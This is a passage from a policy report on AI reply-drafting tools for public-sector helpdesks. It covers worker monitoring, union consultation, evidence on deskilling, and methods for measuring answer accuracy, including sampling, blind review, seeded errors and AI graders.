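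Qin and colleagues group these problems into psychological strain and the effort of learning the tool's weaknesses and of making its output follow company rules. Agents were also glad to have less to remember, so the interviews don't show whether strain rose or fell overall.

CDTFA's managers have a reasonable case for the tool despite such problems. If an agent can find an answer without asking a senior colleague, that colleague can keep helping callers. Staff borrowed at peak times are doing unfamiliar work and may benefit most from a quick search. The department also hopes the tool will improve training and morale. Brandon Taylor, an agent who had used the tool for two weeks, told Government Technology that it made callers' questions easier to narrow down and shortened his calls.

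New staff stand to save the most time, as they have in private customer support, but they are the least able to check the suggested replies. Agents who tried the California tool before its launch asked how newer colleagues would recognise a wrong or incomplete answer.

### Pace and monitoring

An agent who finishes a call sooner usually gets another call. CDTFA's estimate of 10,000 extra calls a year assumes this, but for 120 agents it means only about one more call each every two or three working days. If answers took half as long, as they reportedly did with Caddy, an agent could take nearly twice as many calls in a shift and would have to check a draft for each one. Anica Walls, president of SEIU Local 1000, the union representing CDTFA's staff, worries about workloads and service quality if managers expect more output because of AI.

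Agents would have more control over their pace if they could use part of the time saved to check suggestions or take breaks between calls. CDTFA lets them decide whether to use the assistant, which protects those who find it slow or unreliable. But they could in effect have to use it if the department bases its call-length targets on the fastest users.

The software that helps an agent also records the agent's work. The trial contract required SymSoft to track the number of queries, how long they took, the length of calls and chats, and how many enquiries were resolved. The department needs such figures to tell whether the tool works, but if they were broken down by agent, they could also show who is slow or who often rejects suggestions. One of the state's aims for the project was to "improve monitoring of operations". CDTFA's director, Trista Gonzalez, has described looking for patterns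 in calls to anticipate what customers need, which does not require judging individual agents.

Staff at another California department have already objected to monitoring. In May 2026, SEIU Local 1000 met the Department of Social Services about its introduction of Amazon Connect, the phone system CDTFA also uses. The union asked about recordings, access to voicemail, scorecards and whether managers could use the data to discipline staff. Members also reported pressure to take more calls and be more available. The department replied that duties and performance expectations had not changed, and that the scorecards were "currently informational" and not intended for discipline.

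The word "currently" allows for a later change. Call data can show that an agent spent a long time on a call, but not that she prevented an error. A written rule on who may see individual data, and for what purpose, would protect staff better than a statement of present intentions.

### The dispute over consultation

In April 2025 SEIU Local 1000 joined the governor's office in a statement celebrating the state's AI projects. The union used the statement to call for workers to have "a real voice" in how the tools were developed and used. Five months later Walls told a reporter that workers hadn't had as much say as she wanted. She said the union had met the department about the technology but was sometimes notified too late to influence it.

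Roy Kennedy, a spokesman for the state's Government Operations Agency, was surprised and said union representatives had been involved from the start. He said they had met state officials more than a dozen times about the governor's executive order on AI. Walls still maintained that the invitations came too late, though she gave no specific examples of exclusion.

Both accounts could be accurate. A dozen meetings about an order that covers the whole state government may include little discussion of how one call centre tool will affect its agents. CDTFA's agents tested the assistant and commented on it before the launch, but by then the department had defined the problem and chosen the two suppliers. If agents had helped write the requirements, they could have asked for protected time for checking or limits on individual performance data, neither of which is in the trial's acceptance criteria.

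In contract talks in June 2026, SEIU Local 1000 (2026), which represents nearly 100,000 state workers, proposed protections against the misuse of AI and demanded higher pay. Pennsylvania's governor and SEIU Local 668, the union for the state's social services and benefits staff, had already announced a partnership on introducing generative AI in March 2025. In *Bargaining Victory*, Miller and Conti-Cook (2025) call the partnership's protections for workers and the public strong, but they had advised the union's president and are not neutral.

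## Whether agents lose or gain skill

Working with suggested replies for months could weaken or strengthen agents' own skills. Experienced agents may forget rules they no longer look up. New agents may answer enquiries without learning the rules, or they may learn faster because each good draft is an example of how to answer. These effects can all occur in the same office, so an average across its staff could hide them.

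### The skills at stake

To answer the mother in the school admissions example, an agent has to find the rule on late applications and its exception, apply them to her family, and ask where the new home is. An agent who works from a draft must also notice when the draft is wrong, which depends on the other skills. An agent who has never read about the exception won't notice when the draft leaves it out.

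A drafting tool does nearly all of the searching and much of the work of applying rules to a case, but agents still have to ask for missing information unless the tool is designed to do so. Searching is therefore the skill most likely to fade. A helpdesk might accept that if its tool shows the source of each statement, but agents who search the manuals also come across related rules and exceptions that they may need later.

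Agents who read a rule in a draft also get less practice recalling it. Having to remember a rule strengthens the memory, while reading it may not. Similarly, people who follow GPS directions learn less about the route than people who use a map.

Agents may also get fewer easy cases to learn on. Recorded messages and public chatbots such as GOV.UK Chat answer many routine questions, so a newcomer may start with the difficult ones. Agents who ask the tool also have fewer conversations with colleagues. California's tax department counts this as a benefit because it frees senior staff, but junior staff also learn from those conversations. Caddy keeps part of the exchange by returning the supervisor's comments to the adviser.

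### Support agents who learned from suggestions

The best evidence that staff learn from suggestions comes from private-sector customer support. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 agents, most of them in the Philippines, who gave small American businesses technical help by chat. About 1,600 of them received an AI tool that suggested replies, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021. Its developer had trained it on past chats, giving extra weight to those of the best agents.

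Agents with the tool solved 15% more problems per hour on average. The least skilled fifth improved by 36%, while the most skilled fifth showed no significant change. New agents without the tool began at about 1.8 problems an hour and took eight to ten months to reach 2.5. New agents who had it from the start reached that rate in two months.

Those figures measure how agents performed with the tool. To find out what agents had learned, Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked at outages, when technical failures stopped the suggestions for a few minutes to a few hours. During outages, agents who had been using the tool finished chats 15% to 25% faster than before they had it. The gain was small if the outage came a month after they started using the tool and larger after three months. It appeared among agents who had followed the suggestions closely from the beginning, but not among those who had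 often ignored them.

This suggests that agents had learned something lasting, though the test has weaknesses. It measured only how long chats took, because the company had no record of whether each chat solved the problem. An agent who quickly gave a wrong answer would have counted as improved. Agents also gained more speed when the tool was down than when it was working (10% to 15%), which learning alone can't easily explain. Customers may have asked different questions during outages, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge, and outages were so rare that the estimates are imprecise.

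Government agents might learn less from a drafting tool than the support agents did, or learn something different. The support agents saw phrases and questions that had worked for their best colleagues. A tool that drafts from briefing packs shows new staff the department's wording, but not how a good agent gets the relevant facts from a confused caller. A department could reduce this difference by giving the tool good past replies as examples, if someone removes them when the rules change.

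The company's best agents did slightly worse with the tool. They solved a smaller share of problems and their customers were a little less satisfied, yet they followed more suggestions over time. This doesn't show that they forgot their skills, because they still had the tool. They may have found it distracting, or accepted an adequate suggestion instead of writing a better reply. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese company Alibaba, also found that AI disrupted the work of top performers. Letting experienced agents turn suggestions off, as California's tax department does, would avoid some of this harm.

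### Doctors who went back to working unaided

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspicious spots on the video. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such a tool in late 2021. The centres used it only on some days, so the researchers could compare unaided examinations from the three months before it was introduced with those from the three months after.

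Before the tool arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. Afterwards they did so in 22.4% of 648, a drop of six percentage points (plausible range 1.6 to 10.5). The doctors had almost 28 years' experience on average, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Patients in the second period were slightly younger, and more of them were men. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but the study had no comparison centre that never used AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, notes that seasonal variation or a change in the mix of patients could also explain the result. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination stayed the same, so any loss may have been mainly in finding less serious growths.

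Even if AI caused the drop, the doctors may not have lost their skill, since three months is a short time to lose something built up over decades. They may have got used to waiting for a mark on the screen and looked less carefully when none appeared. The study can't separate these explanations, but the difference matters to a helpdesk because agents could stop reading closely long before they forget the rules. A reminder might correct careless reading but not forgotten rules.

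A later trial in Norway found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) measuring 5 mm or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
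|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors improved while they had the tool. After it was removed, their results, adjusted for differences between patients, were not significantly different from their results before they had it. The experienced doctors barely changed at any stage.

The Norwegian results are reassuring but don't rule out a modest loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error allows a fall of about five points, nearly as large as the Polish one. The inexperienced doctors gained an average of around 17 months of experience between the first and last phases, and might have improved in that time without AI. Because the trial had no group that never had AI, it can't show whether the tool slowed their learning.

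Other colonoscopy research is more encouraging for beginners. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with AI did better on quality measures when they later worked independently. But they compared only six doctors, so individual differences could easily explain the result.

None of these studies shows how large any effect on a helpdesk would be. Colonoscopy is a visual search for the same kinds of growth year after year, whereas helpdesk agents apply written rules that change. Nava's pilot with caseworkers is closer to helpdesk work, but the caseworkers used the chatbot too rarely to gain or lose much skill.

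### Programmers who finished the task but learned less

For new agents, the risk is that the tool stops them learning skills they don't yet have. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested this with 52 programmers who had to learn an unfamiliar programming library (a set of ready-made code). They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks. Half could ask an AI assistant that could write the whole solution, and the other half had only the instructions and web search. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

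The group with AI scored lower on the quiz. Shen and Tamkin put the difference at 17%, although the gap they report, 4.15 points out of 27, is 15.4%. InfoQ (2026) gives average scores of 50% with AI and 67% without, a gap of 17 percentage points. On any of these figures, the gap was about a sixth of the available marks, and the AI group wasn't significantly faster. The group without AI learned more even though four of its members ran out of time on the second task. Everyone with AI finished both tasks.

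The largest gap was in debugging, or finding out why code doesn't work, which is the skill closest to spotting a wrong draft reply. Programmers without AI typically ran into three errors and had to solve them, while those with AI ran into one. Shen and Tamkin think the first group learned by working through their errors.

Quiz scores seem to have depended heavily on how people used the assistant. Of the 24 AI users whom the researchers could classify, 12 relied on it to write or fix their code and averaged about 33%. The other 12, who asked it to explain ideas or to provide explanations along with the code, averaged about 69%, roughly the same as people who had no AI. But everyone chose their own approach, so the second group may have been keener or more able to begin with. Typing out the AI's code by hand instead of pasting it made no noticeable difference to scores, so making agents retype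 a draft is unlikely to teach them much.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), an overview, reports other randomised studies with results in both directions. In one with 211 people, access to an assistant raised later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the 50th to about the 61st percentile. Most of the gain lasted at least a week. In trials with 1,222 people in total, assistance lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations, enough to move an average person down to about the 34th percentile. The gains were concentrated among people who asked for explanations, and the losses among people who asked for solutions. These comparisons also depend on how people chose to use the tool, but they agree with Shen and Tamkin's findings.

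A suggested reply gives agents a solution without an explanation, and they don't have to think of a question to get it. They could therefore lose more skill than the programmers did, who at least had to describe what they wanted. But the programmers had only an hour with the material, and their jobs didn't depend on it. A benefits agent may deal with the same income rule dozens of times in a month and learn it through repetition. Shen and Tamkin also didn't include a group that had help from a person. A trainee without a drafting tool would often ask a supervisor, who might also give the answer without explaining it.

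### How lost skill affects the answers sent

If 10% of drafts were wrong and agents caught 70% of those, the public would receive wrong drafts in 3% of cases. If agents lost skill and caught only 40%, the figure would double to 6%. At the Department for Education's projected 800 enquiries a month, agents would send 48 wrong drafts a month instead of 24.

In the caseworker experiment, caseworkers resisted wrong suggestions more often on easy questions than on hard ones, which gives some reason to expect that staff who know more will catch more wrong suggestions. But caseworkers still got most of the easy questions wrong when the suggestion was wrong, so a catch rate of 70% is optimistic even for skilled staff.

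Better drafts could make up for lost skill. If agents caught only 40% of wrong drafts, they would miss the other 60%. To keep the share of all drafts that are wrong and still get sent at 3%, the share of wrong drafts would have to fall to 3% ÷ 0.6, or 5%. The tool's accuracy would therefore need to rise from 90% to 95%. The table extends the calculation to other catch rates.

| Catch rate | Wrong drafts sent if 10% are wrong | Tool accuracy needed to keep this at 3% |
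|---|---|---|
| 70% | 3% | 90% |
| 55% | 4.5% | 93.3% |
| 40% | 6% | 95% |
| 20% | 8% | 96.3% |
| 0% | 10% | 97% |

Improvement on this scale is realistic. GOV.UK Chat has more than halved its share of inaccurate answers since its earliest benchmark. If a tool were 97% accurate, a helpdesk could send its drafts unchecked and still send no more wrong ones than in the original example.

But this only keeps the number of errors the same. At 95% accuracy, agents who still caught 70% of wrong drafts would let through errors in 1.5% of all drafts, half as many. The remaining errors may also be harder to catch than those that better technology removes. Many are likely to concern local practice or recent rule changes, where models do badly and agents most need their own knowledge. Agents also need that knowledge when the system is down or the guidance is wrong.

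### How an agency could detect a change

Ordinary performance figures don't show how well agents would work without the tool. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, people's speed while using AI overestimated how well they did afterwards without it. Those who had asked the AI for help later solved 3.42 puzzle items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't asked. People chose whether to ask, so those who did may have been weaker solvers to begin with. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), which follows 10,419 competitive programmers, makes the similar point that two people can produce the same work with AI although only one of them has learned to do it.

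A department therefore has to test staff without suggestions more than once. The first test should take place before the tool is introduced, because the department can't measure that starting point later. General ability tests are no substitute. In *Efficiency Without Cognitive Change*, Benítez, Ceballos and colleagues (2025) found that four weeks of using ChatGPT made no measurable difference to 15 people's scores on subjects such as vocabulary and arithmetic, compared with 15 people who worked without it. An agent could do as well as before on those tests and still have forgotten how a cash gift affects a benefit claim.

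The questions should come from the job and test each skill separately. In one exercise, agents could look up a rule with the manuals open, and in another, apply a rule from memory. A third could leave out a fact that agents need to ask the client for, and a fourth could contain a draft with a mistake to find. Each round needs new questions of similar difficulty, including some about rules that have recently changed.

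Even repeated tests can mislead without a comparison group, as the colonoscopy studies show. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, define what they call the skilling effect:

skilling effect = average result of people who have just lost the tool − average result of people who never had it

Former users of the tool and people who never had it both work without AI when their skill is measured. If former users get 74% of answers right and the others get 80%, the effect is minus six percentage points, which indicates deskilling. A positive effect would mean that the tool had taught its users something. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes over repeated use.

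In one proposed design, some people always have the tool, some never have it, and others start or stop using it at different times. A department with 80 agents could use a simple version of this design and assign people to the groups at random.

| Group of 20 agents | First six months | Next six months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Suggestions | Suggestions |
| 2 | No suggestions | No suggestions |
| 3 | No suggestions | Suggestions |
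| 4 | Suggestions | No suggestions |

After six months, everyone takes a test without AI, and the department compares the 40 agents in groups 1 and 4 with the 40 in groups 2 and 3. At the end of the year, group 4's results show whether any lost skill has come back. Most departments will introduce a tool in stages because they can't train everyone at once, so choosing the order at random would add little work. It may be harder to justify keeping the tool from group 2 for the whole year if it clearly helps.

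With 20 questions per agent, the comparison after six months would have a margin of error of about plus or minus six percentage points (assuming average scores are around 75% and agents' true abilities typically differ by ten points). It could detect a large drop like the one in the example above, but could not reliably detect a drop of two or three points. Adjusting for each agent's first score would make the comparison more precise. A small helpdesk would have to pool its results with those of other helpdesks.

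Outages allow a cheaper check. After each one, the department can have someone review the accuracy of the answers agents gave without the tool, which the study of support agents lacks. The department should follow the same agents over time, because turnover can look like a change in skill. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that fewer new agents left once they had the tool. If more beginners stay, average skill may fall even though no agent has become less skilled.

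The department should also record when it changes the model or the guidance, as either change could affect the results. Given the objections to scorecards in California, staff are more likely to take the tests seriously if managers promise not to use individual results for discipline.

### Rotation and training

Regular shifts without suggestions are the obvious way to keep agents' skills in use, and they reduce output only slightly. If a tool raises output by 15%, as in private customer support, working without it one day in five reduces the week's output by about 2.6%. At the California tax helpdesk, where the tool saved 1.5% of the time spent on calls, the reduction would be about 0.3%.

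Practising without suggestions may do more harm to accuracy. Caseworkers without suggestions did much worse than those who had them, so new agents who practise unaided on live enquiries could give the public more wrong answers. They could practise more safely on closed enquiries with known answers, or have a supervisor check their replies. Experienced agents know more of the rules, so they can work unaided on live enquiries with less risk.

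There is also some doubt that rotation works. The Polish doctors already alternated between days with and without AI, yet their unaided results fell. If AI did cause the fall, regular unaided work wasn't enough to prevent it. Doctors and agents learn little from unaided work if nobody tells them what they missed. Rotation is more likely to help if someone reviews the unaided answers and goes through the mistakes with the agent soon afterwards.

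Training can address how agents use the tool. The support agents' only training on the software was a three-hour introduction. Their managers also coached them weekly, but often pointed out weak figures, such as slow handling times, without suggesting how to handle a problem better. A supervisor who corrects a draft has a much more useful example to discuss: the original question, the wrong answer and the rule that shows why it is wrong.

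The results from programming suggest that the tool should give beginners an explanation before an answer. A trainee version could show the agent the relevant guidance, let them write a reply and only then show the AI's draft. None of these studies tested this on a helpdesk, and it would be too slow for live calls. It could work for emails in the first few months, when speed matters less and agents learn the most.

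Wang and Baiocchi recommend matching the remedy to how the tool's effect changes over time. If people do worse with the tool at first and then improve, they need realistic practice before they handle live cases. If the tool helps at first but the benefit fades, they need regular refresher training, or suggestions only on the cases where these are most useful. Interviews can help establish whether staff have begun to accept all suggestions or ignore them all, since the two habits call for different training.

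Supervisors need to be able to work without the tool, even if some agents don't, because agents turn to them when a draft looks doubtful. Most of today's supervisors learned the rules before drafting tools existed. If a department can give only some of its staff practice without the tool, it makes sense to start with the agents likely to become supervisors.

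## How to measure and control the quality of answers

A department can't tell whether suggested replies have improved its answers unless it knows how accurate those answers were before. Canadian auditors measured accuracy by phoning the national tax helpdesk and checking what staff told them.

### How often staff are right without AI

For *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025), auditors from the Office of the Auditor General of Canada called the tax agency 167 times between February and May 2025. They asked general questions about taxes and benefits, which an agent could answer without opening anyone's file.

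| Subject | Accurate answers | Complete answers |
|---|---|---|
| Individual taxes | 17% | 17% |
| Benefits | 56% | 33% |
| Business taxes | 54% | 31% |

The Canada Revenue Agency's *Standing Committee on Public Accounts (PACP)* (2025), a statement and briefing notes for a parliamentary hearing, accepts the findings but describes 167 calls as a small sample. If about 50 of them concerned individual taxes, the margin of error around the 17% score is about ten percentage points, so chance can't explain such a low score. A stronger reason for doubt is that the auditors chose the questions, so the results don't show how staff do on the questions people usually ask.

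The auditors also listened to 153 recordings of real calls, in which staff did much better. On general questions, accuracy was 50% for individual taxes, 89% for benefits and 80% for business taxes. On questions about the caller's own file, it was 93%, 98% and 71% respectively. Only about a fifth of calls are general, so each percentage for general questions may be based on about ten recordings.

The agency's own reviewers assessed more than 132,000 calls in 2024–25 and found 94% accuracy. The agency told Parliament that the auditors had confirmed this figure for calls about a taxpayer's own file. That claim is roughly true for individual taxes and benefits but not for business taxes. The large sample reduces the margin of error to about a tenth of a percentage point, but it doesn't correct for mistakes the reviewers miss.

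When the auditors rechecked 51 of these reviews, they found that reviewers had mostly overlooked missing information. The agency had rated every business tax call in the sample accurate and complete, but the auditors judged 90% accurate and only 50% complete. In one review, the reviewer had assessed only one answer and marked the call accurate, although the agent's other answers were wrong.

In February 2026, the Canada Revenue Agency told taxpayers in *Tax Tip* (2026) that staff gave accurate information 92% of the time. Four months later, the Office of the Taxpayers' Ombudsperson reported in *Taxpayers' Ombudsperson's 2025-2026 annual report highlights surge in complaints and seven recommendations* (2026) that information from contact centre agents was the most prominent concern among complainants, many of whom said it was incomplete, inaccurate or unclear. Complaints can't provide an error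 rate, because people who never discover a mistake don't complain, but these make it hard to believe that the problem of inaccurate answers is nearly solved.

The auditors also asked the agency's chatbot, Charlie, six questions, and it got two right. Other AI tools available to the public got five right. Six questions are too few to rank the tools, since a chatbot that gets two of six right could have a true accuracy between about 4% and 78%. For a fair comparison, a department would have to ask its staff and the tool the same questions, and use hundreds of them.

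### Building a test before launch

The food assistance benchmark that Gosciak and colleagues built for their experiment with caseworkers is a good model for such a test. Its questions come from common errors by agency staff, such as those listed more than 200 times in official records. Each record gives the part of the case that was wrong, such as the deduction for housing costs, and how it went wrong. GPT-4 wrote five questions for each combination of part and error, using examples based on the SNAP auditors' work. Where the results were poor, the auditors wrote better examples and the researchers tried again.

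For the published dataset *SNAP_scenarios*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues produced more than 3,400 questions. Auditors chose 770 of them for realism, and at least two auditors checked every answer. A helpdesk could build a similar set of questions from its complaints, successful appeals and corrected replies, and have two experts check each answer. If the experts disagree, the guidance itself may be ambiguous, which is worth finding out before a tool starts to quote it.

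Questions built from common errors expose weaknesses well, but they don't show how a tool would perform in everyday use. The caseworkers said only about half of the questions resembled situations they dealt with. A department therefore also needs a random selection of past enquiries, with personal details removed and the original wording kept. During its website pilot, the Government Digital Service found that people phrased some questions in ways GOV.UK Chat couldn't answer with confidence, and some got no answer. Neatly written test questions would probably not have revealed this problem.

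Each question in the SNAP benchmark comes with five facts about the client, such as age, disability and employment. In most cases, changing the client's age or gender doesn't affect the answer. In 25 of the 770 questions, the right answer depends on a particular combination of facts. For example, a client over 60 can deduct medical travel, but a younger client with no disability can't. A tool that allows the deduction for both gets half marks if the two versions are scored separately, when it should get none because it didn't take age into account. A department can count such a pair as correct only if both answers are right. It can also add a third version that leaves out the client's age, where the right response is to ask for it.

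Only about 3% of the benchmark's questions are of this kind. A helpdesk should use a larger share, because caseworkers did worse on these questions than on others, with or without AI suggestions.

The researchers released 500 questions and supply the other 270 only on request. Once questions and answers are on the web, a model may learn them in training and score well without being any better at the task. A department's own test can lose its value in a similar way if developers keep adjusting the tool's instructions until it passes, because the score then mainly shows that the tool can handle those questions. The department should therefore keep part of the test hidden from the people who adjust the tool, and use that part only before launch and after major changes.

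A drafting tool should be tested in the form in which staff will use it, with a complete email as the question and a complete reply as the answer. Nava's chatbot answered 85% of the questions in the experiment correctly when they were multiple choice, but only 76% when it had to write its own answers. The written answers often lost marks for dwelling on minor details that didn't answer the question.

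Finally, staff have to take the test as well. The SNAP auditors had labelled each question easy, medium or hard, but when the questions were re-sorted by how well caseworkers answered them without suggestions, only 61% of the "easy" ones and 52% of the "hard" ones kept their label. Some of this mismatch is chance, because few people answered each question, but it suggests that experts can't reliably predict where staff will struggle. A department could give one group of agents the questions alone and another group the questions with the tool's drafts, including its wrong ones. It would then know how accurate the staff and the tool are, both separately and together.

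### How many replies to check after launch

Once the tool is in use, the department needs to check a random sample of the replies it sends. Suppose a reviewer checks 300 and finds no serious error. If 1% of all replies contained one, the chance of 300 clean replies in a row would be:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

If a check of 300 replies finds no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 1%. At a helpdesk that answers 800,000 enquiries a year, that would be 8,000 seriously wrong answers. This upper limit is three divided by the number of replies checked, so finding no serious errors in 3,000 replies would lower it to 0.1%.

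Estimating a rate takes more work than ruling out a high one. The number of replies to check is:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ m²

Here p is the expected error rate, m is the acceptable margin of error, and 1.96 is the standard value for 95% confidence.

| Expected error rate | Margin of error | Replies to check |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 percentage points | about 380 |
| 10% | 2 percentage points | about 860 |
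| 5% | 1 percentage point | about 1,800 |
| 1% | 0.5 percentage points | about 1,500 |

These numbers hardly depend on the size of the helpdesk unless it is small. The Department for Education expects its tool to handle about 9,600 enquiries a year, and would have to check about 1,300 of them to estimate a 1% rate to within half a percentage point. The department might accept a wider margin, or spread the checks over the year and notice changes later.

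The Canadian agency reported spending over 130,000 hours on its quality reviews, or about an hour per call. At that pace, 1,500 reviews would take one person most of a year, which is a lot for a small team but about 1% of what the agency already does. The agency also uses its reviews to coach individual agents, which requires several reviews per person. Yet they led to only 2,200 hours of coaching, feedback or training in 2024–25, less than half an hour per agent. In July 2025 the agency cut reviews from eight to five per agent per month to save money. Fewer, more careful reviews could give a better estimate of accuracy and leave more time for coaching.

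Software should pick the sample from all the answers given. A sample chosen by agents or managers, or taken only from complaints, won't represent the rest. For phone calls, reviewers need the recording, since the caller never saw the draft.

### Checking the costly answers more often

A simple random sample contains few of the replies that can do the most harm if they are wrong. Suppose that 5% of a helpdesk's enquiries concern reportable income, legal deadlines or immigration status. A sample of 1,500 replies would include only about 75 on these subjects. The department could instead check 750 replies on these subjects and 750 on everything else.

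If reviewers find errors in 45 of the high-risk replies (6%) and 15 of the others (2%), the department can't simply add them up and report 60 errors in 1,500, or 4%. It deliberately checked too many high-risk replies, so it has to give each group its true weight:

0.05 × 6% + 0.95 × 2% = 2.2%

That is about 17,600 wrong answers a year, of which 2,400 are in the high-risk group. The department can use the total to decide whether the tool is accurate enough overall, and the high-risk figure to see where a supervisor's time would prevent the most harm.

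Reviewers should also record how serious each error is, because an average quality score can hide a small share of dangerous answers. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. In one simulation with 100 invented messages from cancer patients, doctors reported that the drafts made them more efficient, but about 7% of the drafts carried a risk of severe harm or death.

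### Reviewing without the draft in view

A quality reviewer who reads the reply first has the same problem as the agent who read the draft, because fluent text gives little sign of what it leaves out. The Canadian reviewers had the most trouble with missing information, though they were checking answers given without AI drafts.

In a blind review, the reviewer reads only the original enquiry and the current guidance, and notes what a correct answer must contain before opening the reply. In the school admissions example, the reviewer would write down the deadline, the exception for families moving to another council's area, and the need to ask where the new home is. A reply that gives only the deadline would then clearly fail. The reviewer also shouldn't know whether the agent used a suggestion, since an opinion about AI could influence the verdict.

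Blind review takes longer because the reviewer has to work out each answer from scratch, so a department may have time to do it for only part of the sample. It can use the results to correct the error rate estimated from ordinary review. If reviewers find errors in 2% of replies in ordinary review and in 5% of the same replies in blind review, they are missing more than half of the errors in ordinary review, and the department should raise its overall estimate to account for this. Having a second person blind-review some of the same replies would show how much the verdicts depend on the reviewer.

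### Planting errors to measure the catch rate

Sampling sent replies shows how many wrong answers reach the public but not how many wrong drafts staff stop. A department could compare stored drafts with the replies staff sent, but it would have to check many drafts to find enough wrong ones. If 5% of drafts are wrong, it would have to check about 1,000 to find 50.

Seeded errors are a shortcut. The department inserts a wrong draft on purpose and records whether the agent corrects or rejects it. If the agent approves it, the software stops the reply before it goes out and shows a correct draft instead. If agents catch 30 out of 50, the catch rate is 60%, and the margin of error is:

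1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 50) ≈ 0.14

The true rate is therefore probably between 46% and 74%. Narrowing the margin to five points would take about 370 seeded errors.

The experiment by Gosciak and colleagues shows how to design such a check, although it was a test rather than live work. The researchers spread plausible wrong suggestions from real language models fairly evenly through the 45 questions and chose the exact positions at random, so that nobody could predict the next one. A helpdesk should also keep planted errors rare. If every tenth draft contained one, agents would probably read more carefully than usual, and the measured catch rate would be too high.

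Planted errors aren't suitable for judging individuals, because an agent who catches three out of five could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. Staff should know that the department plants errors and reports only team results. An agent who misses one should see the correct rule straight away. The method works for email, where software can hold a reply, but not for phone calls, where the agent may read the draft aloud before it can be stopped. Phone teams would have to use practice calls.

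A helpdesk can also use the catch rate to estimate how many drafts were wrong before agents checked them. If agents catch 60% of wrong drafts, they miss 40%, so if 2% of replies contain an error from the draft, the share of wrong drafts is 2% ÷ 0.4, or 5%. With a catch rate between 46% and 74%, the share could be between 3.7% and 7.7%. This assumes that real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones. If the planted errors were more obvious, the measured catch rate would be too high, and so would the estimated share of wrong drafts.

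### What the convenient measures miss

Software records acceptance rates, editing, and handling times automatically, so managers tend to have plenty of these figures and few on accuracy. The acceptance rate can rise because the drafts have improved or because agents have stopped reading them. It can also stay the same when drafts improve. In one hospital trial that Hu and colleagues reviewed, doctors marked fewer drafts as bad after the model was given new instructions, but they didn't use more drafts.

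Edit distance measures how much of the draft the agent changed, but not how important the changes were. Changing "you don't have to report the gift" to "you have to report the gift" removes only one word, but may save the client from a debt. Rewriting a friendly opening changes two lines without preventing any such harm. In another of the hospital trials, doctors kept the AI's pleasantries and rewrote the substance. Their replies could have the same moderate edit distance as replies in which someone polished the tone and left an error in place.

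Handling time can stay the same while accuracy changes a great deal. In the caseworker experiment, people took a median of about 37 seconds per question with suggestions and 38 without, but those with suggestions got far more answers right. Handling time can also stay the same when suggestions benefit staff. Doctors and other staff at one American health system took as long to answer messages with suggestions as they had before, but reported significantly less work exhaustion.

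Members of the public can judge whether a reply was quick and polite, but they may not be able to tell whether it was correct, because they asked without knowing the answer. The Government Digital Service found that people were more satisfied with GOV.UK Chat when it simulated faster responses. In a study of patient messages, laypeople were more satisfied with AI replies than with doctors' replies, but their satisfaction didn't always match what clinicians thought of the information. Surveys can also leave out the people with most to complain about. The Canadian tax agency reported that 77% of callers were satisfied, but its surveys covered fewer than 2% of answered calls and excluded people who had failed to get through. Complaints about its contact centres had risen by 145% in three years.

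These measures do more damage when they affect people's jobs. The Canadian agency based 22.5% of an agent's performance score on handling time, another 22.5% on keeping to the schedule, and 9% on accurate and complete answers. If an agency that scored staff this way introduced suggested replies, an agent who took an extra minute to check each draft could lose more on speed than she gained on accuracy. The Canadian agency agreed to review its system by September 2026 and give accuracy more weight. It would make sense for any department to do the same before introducing a drafting tool.

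### AI graders and expert reviewers

An AI grader could mark every reply a helpdesk sends, which no team of reviewers could do. Evidence from Vals AI suggests it can help reviewers but not replace them. Vals AI compared four AI graders with SNAP experts on 124 criteria, such as whether an answer gives the right time limit. Each grader agreed with the experts 79% to 81% of the time. The table shows the results for the grader Vals AI chose, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, although the published counts add up to 122, not 124.

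| | Grader passed it | Grader failed it |
|---|---|---|
| Experts passed it | 67 | 15 |
| Experts failed it | 7 | 33 |

The grader passed 7 of the 40 criteria that experts had failed and failed 15 of the 82 that experts had passed. Because it was too strict more often than too lenient, its overall pass rate was 61%, compared with 67% for the experts. A bias of this size may not matter much for ranking models, provided it affects them all equally. Vals AI tested the graders on answers from only one model, OpenAI's GPT 5.5, so the test can't show whether it does.

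On a helpdesk where most replies are correct, false alarms would be a bigger problem. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 replies are wrong and the grader makes mistakes on whole replies at the same rates as on single criteria. It would flag about 16 or 17 of the wrong replies and about 179 of the correct ones. Counting every flagged reply as wrong would give an error rate of nearly 20% instead of 2%.

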